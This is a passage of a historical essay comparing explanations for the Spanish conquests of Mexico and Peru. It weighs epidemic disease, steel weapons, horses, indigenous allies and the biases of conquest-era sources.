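# Disease, Steel, Horses and Tactics in the Spanish Conquests of Mexico and Peru

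## The conquests of Mexico and Peru and the question they pose

In the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, expeditions of a few hundred Spaniards, fighting beside far larger numbers of indigenous allies, overthrew the two most powerful states in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519, and Tenochtitlan, the leading city of the Aztec empire, surrendered on 13 August 1521. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa in November 1532 and entered the Inca capital, Cuzco, a year later, though an Inca court held out in the mountains of Vilcabamba until 1572. Historians disagree about the main cause of these conquests. Some give most weight to epidemic disease, others to steel and horses, to tactics and the capture of rulers, or to the indigenous allies.

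### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés sailed from Cuba early in 1519 without the permission of its governor, Diego Velázquez. Townsend points out in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that this made him legally a traitor. It also shaped much of what he did and wrote afterwards. On the coast he founded the town of Vera Cruz and befriended the Totonacs of Cempoala, recent and unwilling subjects of the Aztec empire. In his *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* he writes that he then ran his ships aground, on the pretext that they were unseaworthy, because he feared that Velázquez's friends and men who were simply afraid would sail home.

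Cortés marched inland on 16 August 1519. Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica (the people of Tenochtitlan) had surrounded but never conquered, fought him in several battles, then made peace and became his main ally. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, where the ruler Moctezuma lodged him and his men for more than five months. In the spring of 1520 Velázquez's captain Pánfilo de Narváez landed with some 900 Spaniards to arrest Cortés, who hurried to the coast, beat Narváez in late May and took over most of his men. While Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Mexica nobles at the festival of Toxcatl, and the people of the city revolted against the Spaniards.

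On the night of 30 June 1520, the Noche Triste or "sad night", the Spaniards fled along the causeways that joined the island city to the shore. Townsend estimates that between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died; other estimates of the Spanish dead are at least twice as high. Smallpox struck the city later that year and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac. Cortés regrouped in Tlaxcala, won over or subdued the towns around the lake, and built thirteen brigantines (small warships with sails and oars). He laid siege to Tenochtitlan in late May 1521, and its last ruler, Cuauhtemoc, surrendered in August.

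### Peru, 1532–1572

Pizarro left Panama in January 1531 with about 180 men and 37 horses in three ships. He spent more than a year moving down the coast of what is now Ecuador, fighting and picking up reinforcements along the way. When he reached the Inca town of Tumbez, he found it in ruins. Its people blamed a great pestilence and a war with the nearby island of Puná.

A larger war had just divided the empire. After the emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, two of his sons, Huascar in Cuzco and Atahualpa in the north, fought over the succession. Atahualpa's generals won, and he was resting with his army near the highland town of Cajamarca when Pizarro climbed to meet him. On 16 November 1532, according to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*, 168 Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa in the town's plaza, captured him and massacred his guards.

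Atahualpa paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver. The Spaniards executed him anyway, in July 1533, and marched on Cuzco with the help of Andean peoples who hated his faction. They entered the city that November and installed another son of Huayna Capac, Manco, as a ruler they expected to control. In 1536 Manco rebelled and besieged Cuzco with a very large army. The siege failed, and he withdrew to Vilcabamba, where he and his sons kept up an independent Inca state for a generation. The viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent the expedition that captured the last of them, Túpac Amaru, and had him beheaded in Cuzco in 1572.

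The Mexican war took a little over two years from landing to surrender. The Peruvian war took an afternoon, a year or forty years, depending on what counts as conquest.

### The two states and their armies

The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, that took tribute from several hundred others. It governed them loosely, leaving local rulers in place in return for tribute, as EBSCO's *Mayan and Aztec military history* notes. The anthropologist Ross Hassig argues in *Aztec Warfare*, according to the publisher's summary on AbeBooks, that the Aztecs held these subjects by threats and an image of power as much as by force. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that a strong military core in the capital was cheaper than garrisons in the provinces, and that gifts of plundered luxuries brought neighbouring cities into the next campaign. An empire run this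 way could raise very large armies while it was winning, but its subjects kept their own rulers and soldiers, and so could change sides with their governments and armies intact.

Boys learned to handle weapons from childhood. According to the World History Encyclopedia, troops from Tenochtitlan and the allied cities marched at the front of a field army, and men owed as tribute marched at the rear. The army fought with bows, slings, thrusting spears, and darts thrown from an atlatl, a hooked stick that lengthens the arm. It also used the macuahuitl, a wooden sword-club edged with blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass that is extremely sharp but breaks easily. Soldiers carried round shields and wore quilted cotton stiffened in salt water. They had no iron or riding animals.

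Inca rule was tighter. The empire stretched about 4,000 kilometres along the Andes, and its subjects paid their taxes in labour, including military service. Officials called men up in units of tens, hundreds and thousands and fed them from state storehouses. On the way to Cajamarca, Pizarro's captain Hernando de Soto found a large walled building in the town of Caxas, full of women spinning and weaving for Atahualpa's army. Caxas and the next town both had storehouses of shoes, salt and food for the troops. The road between them was wide enough for six horsemen abreast, with an inn at the end of each day's journey. Inca soldiers carried slings, spears, and clubs and maces with heads of stone or bronze, and many wore quilted cloth. Llamas carried their baggage but could not carry a man.

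### What the Spaniards brought

Cortés mustered his men on the island of Cozumel before he reached the Mexican mainland, and the sources disagree about how many he had. Mexica Podcast's *Cortes Expedition Personnel* compares their figures. The foot soldier Bernal Díaz counted 508 men plus about 100 sailors. Cortés wrote of 550 Spaniards. His chaplain and biographer Francisco López de Gómara gave 550 plus 50 sailors, and also included 200 Cuban porters, several Africans and a few indigenous women, whom the other two left out. All the counts that mention horses give sixteen.

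The difficulty for Peru is smaller and odder. Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xerez, recorded 67 horsemen and 110 foot soldiers on the march inland. Five horsemen and four foot soldiers then turned back, and he gave the remaining strength as 62 and 102. The number of horsemen is correct, but there should be 106 foot soldiers, which brings the total to 168, the usual figure for Cajamarca.

| Force | Men | Horses | Crossbows and arquebuses | Cannon |
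|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozumel, early 1519 (Díaz) | 508, plus about 100 sailors | 16 | 32 crossbows, 13 arquebuses | 10 brass guns, 4 falconets |
| First battles with Tlaxcala, September 1519 (Cortés) | about 315 on leaving the coast | 13 | 40 crossbows, 5 or 6 arquebuses | 6 |
| Muster for the siege, 28 April 1521 (Cortés, quoted by Townsend) | about 900 | 86 | 118 men with one or the other | 3 large iron, 15 small bronze |
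| March to Cajamarca, autumn 1532 (Xerez) | 164 or 168 | 62 | 20 crossbows, 3 arquebuses | 2 falconets |

An arquebus was an early handgun fired from the shoulder and slow to load; a falconet was a light cannon. Neither force had many of these weapons. Most of the men in both forces fought with steel swords and shields or from horseback. The two rows for 1519 also differ on crossbows, and Díaz admitted that he did not remember that point well.

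The table also leaves out most of the people who fought on the Spanish side. Even before the Tlaxcalan alliance, Spaniards could be a minority in their own raiding party. When Cortés raided villages around his first camp in Tlaxcala, he took his horsemen, about a hundred Spanish foot soldiers, 400 warriors from Cempoala and 300 from Ixtacamaxtitlan, a town on his route. By the siege of 1521, the indigenous allies numbered at least in the tens of thousands.

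### The witnesses and their motives

Cortés sent Charles V five long letters between July 1519 and September 1526, the first two during the Mexican war. Townsend counts them as the only surviving documents from the time of the conquest whose author was certainly there. Cortés also used them to defend himself legally. When he wrote the second, in October 1520, he had lost Tenochtitlan, and his papers had been lost in the retreat. The king had not yet pardoned him for defying Velázquez. Townsend explains that Charles could lawfully annex only lands that submitted freely or that he won in a just war. It therefore suited Cortés to report that Moctezuma had sworn allegiance soon after they met, because any later uprising would then count as treason.

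Cortés reported that oath, and added that he had arrested Moctezuma within a week of arriving and ruled through him for months. Townsend, building on work by the historian Francis Brooks, doubts that the arrest happened so early or gave Cortés such control. Cortés sent nobody word of the arrest at the time, and his account describes Moctezuma sometimes as a prisoner and sometimes as in command. He claimed that human sacrifice stopped while he was in the city, but Díaz, who was also there, remembered it continuing daily. Townsend dates the real arrest to about April 1520, when Narváez's landing left Cortés with nothing to lose. Her case is circumstantial, but the contradictions are real, and they concern one of the most famous examples of a conquistador seizing a king.

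Enemy numbers are the least reliable part of the record. Cortés wrote that more than 100,000 Tlaxcalan warriors surrounded him one day and more than 149,000 attacked his camp the next, and that his men came through the first battle unhurt. In the same letter, he put the province's entire population at 500,000, so the second attack would have involved nearly a third of everyone living there. Conquistadors had good reason to exaggerate the odds against them. Rinke, in *The Changing Interpretation of the Spanish Conquest in the Americas*, notes that they cast themselves as heroes of the chivalric novels then in fashion, beating an empire with a negligible force. Their counts of their own men and horses deserve more trust because they divided plunder partly by rank and by horse, which gave them a reason to keep track.

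Díaz wrote his *True History* in old age. According to Macmillan's textbook introduction, he wrote it because he thought the published accounts were slanted and false, and he worked on it for almost thirty years before sending a copy to Spain in 1575. It was not printed until 1632, and its editor, the friar Alonso Remón, altered that version extensively, according to the introduction to Díaz del Castillo's *The Discovery and Conquest of Mexico*. Díaz is vivid and often candid about fear and muddle, but he is also an old soldier defending his comrades' share of the credit four decades or more after the events.

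The fullest Mexica account is Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, an encyclopaedia of indigenous life that the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua assistants. The assistants, who spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and many of their neighbours, interviewed old men in the 1550s. The historian James Lockhart observed that Book 12 reads like two documents. Up to the Toxcatl massacre it is full of omens and Moctezuma's terror, and after that it is a close, practical record of fighting. Townsend explains this persuasively by pointing out that the old men had probably fought in the war as youths but had never sat in Moctezuma's council, and that the assistants came from the families of priests and nobles whom people blamed for failing to foresee the disaster. Book 12 is therefore good evidence about weapons and combat in its second half, but its first half is poor evidence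 that anyone in 1519 took the Spaniards for gods. That belief is often explained by a legend that the god Quetzalcoatl had promised to return from the east, but Townsend finds no evidence that the legend existed before the conquest, and little other evidence for the belief itself.

The record for Peru is thinner. Markham's *Reports on the Discovery of Peru* collects the earliest eyewitness accounts, by Xerez, Miguel de Estete, Pizarro's brother Hernando and Pedro Sancho. All four belonged to the expedition, and two were Pizarro's secretaries. Xerez describes Pizarro as kind to everyone who submits and attacking only when he has uncovered a plot, as he did on Puná and again on the Chira river, where he burned one chief and the leading men of two communities. Nobody can check whether the plots existed. Pizarro's young cousin Pedro wrote *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms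 of Peru* in 1571, nearly forty years after Cajamarca. The Incas kept records on knotted cords and left no text from the time of the conquest, though Manco's son Titu Cusi dictated a family version in 1570.

### Changing explanations

The conquerors credited God with their victories. Cortés told the king that it truly seemed God had fought on his side, and Spanish chroniclers built on this to claim that Spain was the heir of Rome and would surpass it. In the 1840s the American historian William Hickling Prescott retold the story as a drama centred on Cortés's courage and resourcefulness. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, blames the tradition that followed Prescott for reducing indigenous people to barbarous enemies or helpless victims. This criticism of the tradition is fair, but it is a little unfair to Prescott himself. The headings of his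 *History of the Conquest of Mexico* include Moctezuma's oppression of his subjects and the foes of his empire, so he knew that the Aztec state was divided.

From the 1960s, historians, notably Alfred Crosby, put epidemics near the centre of their explanations, as new estimates suggested a catastrophic loss of American population. Meanwhile, Lockhart and others learned to read the many colonial documents in Nahuatl and other American languages. This work led to the New Conquest History of the 1990s, which treats the Tlaxcalans and others as conquerors with their own aims. Dyck, who belongs to this school, considers it misleading to ask how so few Spaniards beat such large empires, because the winning side was never small.

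He is right about the arithmetic, but it does not solve the puzzle. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Mexica for generations without destroying Tenochtitlan, yet they destroyed it within two years of the Spaniards' arrival. Something the Spaniards brought made a difference, and scholars still give opposing accounts of what it was. Townsend holds that technology, in a broad sense that includes ships and printing as well as steel, made an eventual European victory inevitable. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Aztecs*, a textbook account, denies that technology defeated the Mexica and calls their fall a "political defeat" caused by the deaths of rulers and the defection of allies.

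### One decisive domain or several advantages

The Spaniards may have won because of a decisive domain, a single area in which their advantage was large enough to settle the conflict regardless of the balance elsewhere. If steel and horses were decisive in this sense, the Spaniards would have won without smallpox or their Tlaxcalan allies. Alternatively, they may have had compounding advantages, several moderate ones that each increased the effect of the others. Removing one would then have weakened all the rest, perhaps enough for the conquests to fail.

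It can be hard to tell whether one advantage was decisive or several reinforced each other. Townsend concedes that the Spaniards would have starved or been defeated without their allies, but argues that Spanish technology kept those allies loyal. This could mean that technology was decisive because it preserved the alliances, or that technology and alliances strengthened each other. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing whether the allies would have stayed for other reasons.

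It also matters which outcome is in dispute, because writers on the conquests conflate winning battles, overthrowing a state, and holding the land for centuries. The Spaniards lost very few men in open battle against Tlaxcala in September 1519. No epidemic had yet arrived, so disease played no part in that success, but it did not overthrow a state either. They lost the fight on the causeways in June 1520 but still brought down the Aztec state the following summer. In Peru they captured the head of state in an afternoon, but less than four years later they were fighting for their lives in Cuzco. In Guatemala the Kaqchikel Maya helped Alvarado against their neighbours in the 1520s, then rose against the Spaniards twice. After the famous campaigns, lasting rule depended on continuing migration from Spain, deals with local nobles, and the deaths of most of the indigenous population over the following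 century.

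## The case for disease as the decisive cause

Most of the indigenous population died over the course of a century, but some of the most widely read writers on the conquests believe that disease decided the outcome at the start. The American historian Alfred Crosby gave this argument its modern form in a 1967 article, "Conquistador y Pestilencia", which he reused as a chapter of *The Columbian Exchange* (1972). Crosby granted that steel, firearms, horses and the quarrels of indigenous peoples all helped the Spaniards, but he doubted that these were enough. Most of Africa remained outside European control until the nineteenth century, although in his view its peoples had few technical advantages over the Aztecs and Incas apart from iron. Crosby's explanation was that Africans shared the Old World's diseases, while Americans had been isolated from them for thousands of years.

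William McNeill went further in *Plagues and Peoples* (1976). He asked how Cortés, with fewer than 600 men, could bring down an empire of millions, and concluded that only disease could explain it. In his account, an epidemic paralysed Tenochtitlan just as its people drove the Spaniards out, which gave Cortés time to rest, gather allies and return, although the outbreak actually came a few months later. McNeill also stressed that the disease killed indigenous people and spared Spaniards. He thought that both sides took this as proof that the Christian God was stronger, and that this helped explain why millions of people accepted Spanish rule and Christianity so quickly.

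Jared Diamond brought the argument to its largest audience in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). In a magazine version, "The Arrow of Disease" in *Discover*, he wrote that the winners of past wars were often the armies with the worst germs, and that European microbes killed an estimated 95 per cent of the people of the Americas. He argued that the exchange of diseases was so one-sided because Eurasian farmers had lived for millennia in crowded settlements beside cattle, pigs and other herd animals, whose microbes evolved into human diseases. Native Americans had few domestic animals and so developed few such diseases. This explanation is plausible in general, though biologists have still not found the animal virus that smallpox came from. Diamond attributes the conquests only partly to germs. He credits steel, armour and horses with the Spanish victory at Cajamarca, and argues that disease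 had earlier divided the Inca empire. McNeill comes closest to treating disease as decisive.

### How smallpox weakened the Mexica

Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland in the spring of 1520 with the fleet of Pánfilo de Narváez. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who sailed with the fleet, reported it to Charles V that August. He blamed indigenous auxiliaries from Cuba for infecting first the island of Cozumel and then the country around Cempoala. Many later chroniclers blamed a single African slave instead. The population historian Robert McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, points out that most historians have overlooked the judge's letter. From the coast the disease spread slowly inland to Tepeaca and Tlaxcala and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October.

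Smallpox's most direct effect was to reduce the number of men who could fight. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, one of Cortés's soldiers, testified in the early 1540s that it had killed more than a quarter of the people in the country, including many warriors and captains, and that this had hastened the end of the fighting. He was asking the Crown to reward him for his part in the siege, so he had no obvious motive to credit smallpox. But the Franciscan friar Toribio de Motolinía, who arrived in 1524, wrote that smallpox killed mainly the poor and children, while the siege killed the lords. If he was right, smallpox killed a smaller share of the Mexica army than of the city's population.

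Smallpox did kill many rulers. Cuitlahuac, whom Díaz remembered as the lord who drove the Spaniards out of the city, died of it around the end of November 1520, after ruling for about eighty days. Several lords of Chalco and two rulers of Cuauhtitlan also died. Cuitlahuac's death came at a bad time for the empire. McCaa explains that a new Mexica ruler normally raided subject towns soon after his accession to assert his authority. Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtemoc, had no chance to do this before Cortés began taking those towns from the empire one by one, often through diplomacy.

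The deaths also let Cortés choose new rulers for his allies. In a letter of May 1522, he told the king that so many chiefs were dying that their peoples asked him to name the successors. He was defending his own authority and probably exaggerated how eagerly they asked, but the power to choose their rulers still gave him more control over them than he had before.

Sickness and hunger did further damage among the survivors. The old men who spoke to Sahagún's assistants remembered that the sick could not walk, turn over or raise their heads, and that many starved because nobody was looking after anyone else. The outbreak lasted sixty days in the city and left the warriors greatly weakened. Díaz wrote that the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed in January 1521 because many of its warriors were still too weak to fight.

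McCaa thinks the lack of nursing explains much of the death toll. In Spain smallpox was mostly a childhood illness, so immune adults could bring the sick food and water. In Mexico whole households fell ill together. An outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99 suggests how much difference nursing can make. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died, or 6 per cent. In a settlement about half that size whose people refused it, 163 died, or 74 per cent. The gap is very large, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

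Demoralisation is harder to find in the evidence. PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* lists a lost will to resist among the epidemic's effects, and this is a large part of McNeill's case. Spanish morale certainly rose. Sahagún wrote in 1585 that the Spaniards in Tlaxcala took courage from their reinforcements and from the destruction caused by the pestilence, and firmly believed that God was on their side. But the Mexica had not lost the will to resist, since they defended their city for about eleven weeks in the summer after the epidemic.

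None of this would have helped Cortés much if smallpox had also spread through his own camp. Most of his men were probably immune, because nearly everyone in Spain caught smallpox as a child and survivors are immune for life. The Spanish physician Ruy Díaz de Isla thought it remarkable that he knew a man who had escaped it until after the age of twenty. *Disease is two edged sword* (2017) objects that some of Cortés's soldiers had never been exposed, and that fevers and bronchial illnesses weakened and sometimes killed them. That is a fair point, but fevers that wore down an army over two years are not comparable to a disease that may have killed a quarter of the population in a few months.

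The Spaniards' protection came from childhood infection. McCaa finds no proof that Europeans had also inherited resistance to smallpox. He takes seriously a theory that indigenous Americans were unusually similar genetically, so a virus that had adapted to one member of a family was already well suited to the next. The historian David S. Jones complains that later writers have reduced Crosby's argument to the claim that indigenous Americans had "no immunity". Crosby himself played down genetic weakness and stressed the lack of childhood exposure, along with malnutrition and the social chaos that colonisation caused.

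### How many people died in Mexico

The historian Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that the epidemic was only "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe". He examined the accounts of Cortés, Gómara, Díaz, Motolinía and Sahagún, and concluded that their descriptions of horror originated with Motolinía, who had arranged Mexico's sufferings to match the ten plagues of Egypt. Gómara had copied Motolinía, and Díaz had copied Gómara. If Brooks is right, three apparently independent accounts depend on one friar who did not witness the epidemic and had a religious message to convey.

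McCaa had some sympathy for this argument at first but changed his mind after checking the sources. Vázquez de Ayllón wrote of the great harm smallpox had done two decades before Motolinía finished his history. In 1522, Cortés compared the epidemic with what had happened on the Caribbean islands, where hardly any of the native population was left. Díaz mentions smallpox in five separate episodes, Gómara in three and Motolinía in only one, so Díaz and Gómara cannot simply have copied Motolinía. The Nahuatl annals, which often name 1520 as the year of the pox, are even stronger evidence. The annals of Tecamachalco, a town in the district of Tepeaca, record a "very frightful great smallpox" for that year and omit the Spanish conquest altogether.

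Brooks had also relied on a bad text, Motolinía's *Historia*, which puts deaths at more than half the people in most provinces. The Mexican scholar Edmundo O'Gorman had already shown that this book is a careless abridgement by someone other than Motolinía, probably made in Spain. The fuller *Memoriales* puts deaths at half the people in some provinces and a little less in others, and it discusses at length how Mexico's plagues differed from Egypt's.

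McCaa's case that there was a catastrophe is much stronger than Brooks's case against it. He admits that he is less able to say how large it was. He agrees with Brooks that one-half is too high an estimate of the share of people who died in the country as a whole. He thinks the true share was between a tenth and a half, perhaps near the midpoint of about 30 per cent.

The absolute number of deaths is much less certain. A medical review, *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, estimates that 5 to 8 million people died within six months, a fifth to a third of a population of 25 million. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah derived that population figure from tribute records through a long chain of assumptions, and gave a range of 18 to 30 million. Other scholars put the population as low as 4.5 million, which would mean 0.9 to 1.5 million deaths at the same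 fractions.

Estimates for the hemisphere are no more reliable. Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026) gives three to four million smallpox deaths in the Americas, fewer than the medical review gives for Mexico alone. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) repeats a claim that introduced diseases killed hundreds of millions, more than the highest estimates of the hemisphere's population in 1492.

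Archaeologists have not yet helped much with the count. Smithsonian magazine also describes a 2026 survey by Alex Garcia-Putnam and colleagues, who found no mass grave in the Americas that anyone has linked to colonial smallpox. This is weaker support for Brooks than it first appears, because smallpox often leaves no mark on bone and the graves may not have been excavated yet. Many of the dead may also never have had graves. A friar quoted by PBS wrote that people could not bury so many bodies and pulled the houses down on top of them.

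Ancient DNA offers some support for Brooks's premise, though not for his conclusion. In July 2026 Bruno Romero González and colleagues published the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas, recovered from a woman and a young man in an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile. The virus belonged to an extinct lineage of European origin. Smallpox lost working genes over the centuries, and this lineage had lost fewer than later strains. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, explains that the losses may have made the virus better at multiplying in people and therefore deadlier. The smallpox that the Spaniards carried may thus have been fairly mild in Europe, which fits how Spanish doctors of the period described it. But Shigeki Nakagome, one of the geneticists, told Zimmer that a disease that is mild where most adults are immune can still be terrible where nobody is.

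### The death of Huayna Capac

For Peru, the disease argument rests mainly on the death of Huayna Capac, which set off the war between Huascar and Atahualpa. He died in the north of his empire in the mid-1520s, and his eldest son, Ninan Cuyochi, died soon afterwards. Most historians have blamed smallpox, which they suppose spread from community to community ahead of the Spaniards, from Panama or the Caribbean coast. Diamond concludes that without the epidemic the Spaniards would have faced a united empire.

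No eyewitness described the emperor's last illness or the epidemic around him. In *Why Blame Smallpox?*, McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013) call the documentary evidence for smallpox in Peru before 1558 "thin and contradictory". Their judgment carries more weight because McCaa had firmly defended the case for the Mexican epidemic.

The chroniclers, who depended on what Quechua speakers told them, disagree about the disease. Cieza de León wrote of smallpox and more than 200,000 dead. Cabello de Balboa wrote of a deadly fever. Sarmiento de Gamboa also wrote of fevers, but added that others said smallpox or measles. Quechua had a single phrase for smallpox and measles, *muru oncoy*, roughly "the speckled sickness".

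Kiracofe and Marr (2002), in *The Great Andean Epidemic of 1524-5*, trace how smallpox went from a guess to an accepted diagnosis. In 1913 José Toribio Polo called smallpox probable. In 1951 the medical historian Juan Lastres leaned towards smallpox but wrote that the diagnosis wavered between smallpox and typhus. Henry Dobyns then stated in 1963 that Huayna Capac had caught smallpox and died, and in 1981 Noble David Cook wrote that specialists generally agreed on smallpox. No new evidence had appeared in between. Crosby was more careful than Dobyns or Cook, and in 1967 he described the evidence from the Inca lands as hearsay and smallpox as the best guess.

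Kiracofe and Marr propose that the epidemic was bartonellosis, a bacterial disease native to the Andes and spread by sandflies. It begins with fever and sometimes a rash, and can later produce blood-filled warts. In 1871 it killed some 8,000 railway workers in Peru's Rímac valley. They also argue that the Spaniards had mistaken it for smallpox once before, in 1531, when it struck Pizarro's men on the Ecuadorian coast and killed as many as sixty, a quarter of the party. Miguel de Estete left an eyewitness description of that outbreak, but no one left one of the epidemic that supposedly opened Peru to the Spaniards.

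The weak point of this theory is the distance between the outbreaks. People were already dying in Cuzco, about 1,500 kilometres away, when Huayna Capac fell ill. Large armies and labour gangs might have suffered from bartonellosis in both places, but a disease that passes directly from person to person would explain the spread more easily. Smallpox is still a reasonable guess, as are measles and typhus.

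The genomes from Chile do not settle the question, because the two people they came from lived at some time between 1492 and 1631. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* still describes the evidence on Huayna Capac as inconclusive. The find makes an early, unrecorded epidemic more plausible, however. According to Scientific American's *Chilean mummies reveal a lost lineage of smallpox*, the researchers knew of no historical record of smallpox in that area, so the virus reached places where nobody wrote about it. Live Science's *Skeletons of Incan kids buried 500 years ago found marred with smallpox* describes two small children from an early colonial cemetery on Peru's north coast. Their bones may be evidence of smallpox in Peru before 1558, but not before Pizarro, because the cemetery came into use around 1540.

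If the disease was American, it was lucky for Pizarro but is not evidence for the power of European germs. Even if it was smallpox, the epidemic did not have to lead to civil war. The Incas had no fixed rule giving the throne to the eldest son, and a ruler's death from any cause could set his sons against one another. An epidemic is most useful for explaining why Huayna Capac and Ninan Cuyochi died so close together.

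### The effect on the Spaniards' allies

Smallpox also struck the Spaniards' allies. It reached Tlaxcala before Tenochtitlan, and it killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had argued most forcefully for standing by Cortés after the Noche Triste. If the epidemic weakened both sides alike, it is not clear why it would have helped either.

Defenders of the disease argument can partly answer this by pointing to the timing. Maxixcatzin died after he had secured his people's loyalty, whereas Cuitlahuac died while still trying to rally the empire. The Tlaxcalans also caught the disease earlier, and so may have recovered earlier. McCaa notes that nobody knows whether the Spaniards nursed their sick allies, but no living Spaniards remained in Tenochtitlan to nurse the sick there during the epidemic.

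Smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, but the Spaniards themselves were largely immune. Suppose it killed a third of the Mexica and a third of the Tlaxcalans. The balance between those two peoples would not change, and generations of war on those terms had not brought down Tenochtitlan. Each Spaniard, however, would face a third fewer enemies, and the Spanish share of the combined army would rise by about half. Since there were fewer than a thousand Spaniards among tens of thousands of allies, this would matter only if one Spaniard with his sword, horse or ship was worth a great many other soldiers. Immunity therefore makes disease one of several compounding advantages. It is no reason to think that smallpox would have brought Cortés victory on its own, and other states have come through plagues without being conquered.

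### A century of epidemics

Diamond's estimate of a 95 per cent loss covers the whole of the Americas and does not apply to the Mexica in 1521, though popular accounts often date a loss of 90 per cent or more to the conquest itself. After the smallpox of 1520, central Mexico had measles in 1531, smallpox again in 1538, a great epidemic in 1545, mumps in 1550 and another great epidemic in 1576. Sahagún, who claimed to have buried 10,000 people in Tlatelolco in 1545, thought that year's epidemic even deadlier than the smallpox of 1520. The Spaniards also imposed slavery, forced labour and crushing tribute. If smallpox killed 30 per cent of the original population in 1520 and the total loss by 1600 was 90 per cent, two thirds of the decline came after the first epidemic.

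The long population decline explains Spanish rule much better than it explains the Spanish victories. Simulations by the geographer Thomas Whitmore suggest that too few children were born between epidemics to replace the dead. Juan Bautista Pomar, the historian of Texcoco, wrote in the 1580s that his city had once had 15,000 citizens and now had fewer than 600. A town that shrinks this much cannot raise a large army, and it has lost many of the people who knew how to lead one.

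These deaths also harmed the Spaniards, who lived off indigenous labour. By 1519 disease and mistreatment had nearly emptied the Caribbean islands they had already colonised. According to McCaa, the resulting labour shortage served to justify Cortés's expedition, which was licensed to explore and to bring back captives to look for gold in Cuba. Depopulation had therefore helped to send Cortés to Mexico before smallpox arrived there. In 1576 Sahagún feared that the indigenous people would die out and leave Mexico to wild beasts, since there were too few Spaniards to settle it.

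Disease explains the first victories less well. Cortés fought Tlaxcala before the epidemic, and at Cajamarca Atahualpa had an army fresh from victory. Peru also allows a rough comparison of the effects of disease at different dates. In 1536, about a decade after the epidemic that supposedly ruined the empire, Manco could still gather a very large army and besiege Cuzco. The archaeologist Alan Covey told CIDRAP that census records show the population fell by about half over some thirty years, up to the 1570s. When Toledo's expedition entered Vilcabamba in 1572, Túpac Amaru had a far smaller army than Manco's to send against it.

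## The case for steel, armour and horses

The Spaniards won their first battles against Tlaxcala months before smallpox reached the Mexican mainland, so smallpox cannot explain those victories. The obvious candidates are the steel, armour and horses the Spaniards brought with them. John Guilmartin, an American military historian, made the case for Peru in "The Cutting Edge", an essay on the years 1532 to 1539 that appeared in Andrien and Adorno's *Transatlantic Encounters* (1991). He thought no single factor could account for Spanish success in combat, but argued that the other Spanish advantages took effect within a "tactical matrix" created by hand-held slashing and piercing weapons.

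The Spaniards' horses, armour and guns depended for their effect on the ability to kill at close quarters. Horses can scatter a crowd, but it will gather again if the riders cannot hurt the people they catch. Armour keeps a man alive among his enemies, but this is of little use if he cannot harm them. Gunfire frightens people for a minute or two, and soldiers then have to take advantage of it.

The historian Matthew Restall quoted Guilmartin with approval in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, in a passage that Far Outliers reprinted as *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). Restall went further and rated a steel sword above a horse, a gun and a war dog combined. Guilmartin's version is easier to defend. A horseman's lance is also a hand-held piercing weapon, so his argument does not require a choice between the sword and the horse.

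### Swords against obsidian and bronze

According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the macuahuitl could and did take off a horse's head. But a warrior had to swing it, which took room and briefly exposed his arm and side. Its obsidian blades chipped or shattered on metal, and he could not replace them during a fight. A Spaniard could parry, cut or thrust with his sword. Thrusting was especially useful in a crowd because it needed little space.

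Shields added to the Spanish advantage. Macmillan's textbook *Visualizing History* says that Mexica weapons of wood and stone tended to bounce off Spanish shields and armour. A Spanish sword blow that would have bounced off a European steel shield cut through a Mexica shield of hide and feathers.

Andean soldiers were at a greater disadvantage, because most of their hand weapons were clubs and maces, which crush rather than cut. They also had small axes and hardwood broadswords that supposedly cut like steel, but according to War History Online's *The Defining Features of Incan Warfare*, nothing in their armoury could penetrate as iron or steel did. A steel helmet is good protection against a club. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* concludes that clubs could batter and wound Spaniards and their horses but rarely killed them, and that the Incas' quilted armour gave no protection against steel.

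This helps to explain how a few men could hold off a great many. Only the warriors at the front of an army can reach the enemy, so a swordsman in a close line faces a few opponents at a time. If he wins nearly every exchange, the thousands waiting behind those opponents make little difference until he tires. Restall believes a Spaniard could fight like this for hours, taking bruises and light flesh wounds while killing many people. Numbers start to matter when the line breaks, or when the enemy can attack from places a sword cannot reach. Both happened on the causeways of Tenochtitlan during the Noche Triste.

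### Wounds and deaths

The Spaniards were wounded despite their armour. Díaz described a battle on the Gulf coast in 1519, before Cortés reached Aztec territory, in a passage that appears online as *First Battle fought by Cortez in New Spain*. The first rush of arrows, stones and lances wounded more than seventy men almost at once. One of them, a soldier named Saldaña, died after an arrow struck him in the ear. These casualties suggest that the missiles hit the Spaniards but seldom went deep enough to kill.

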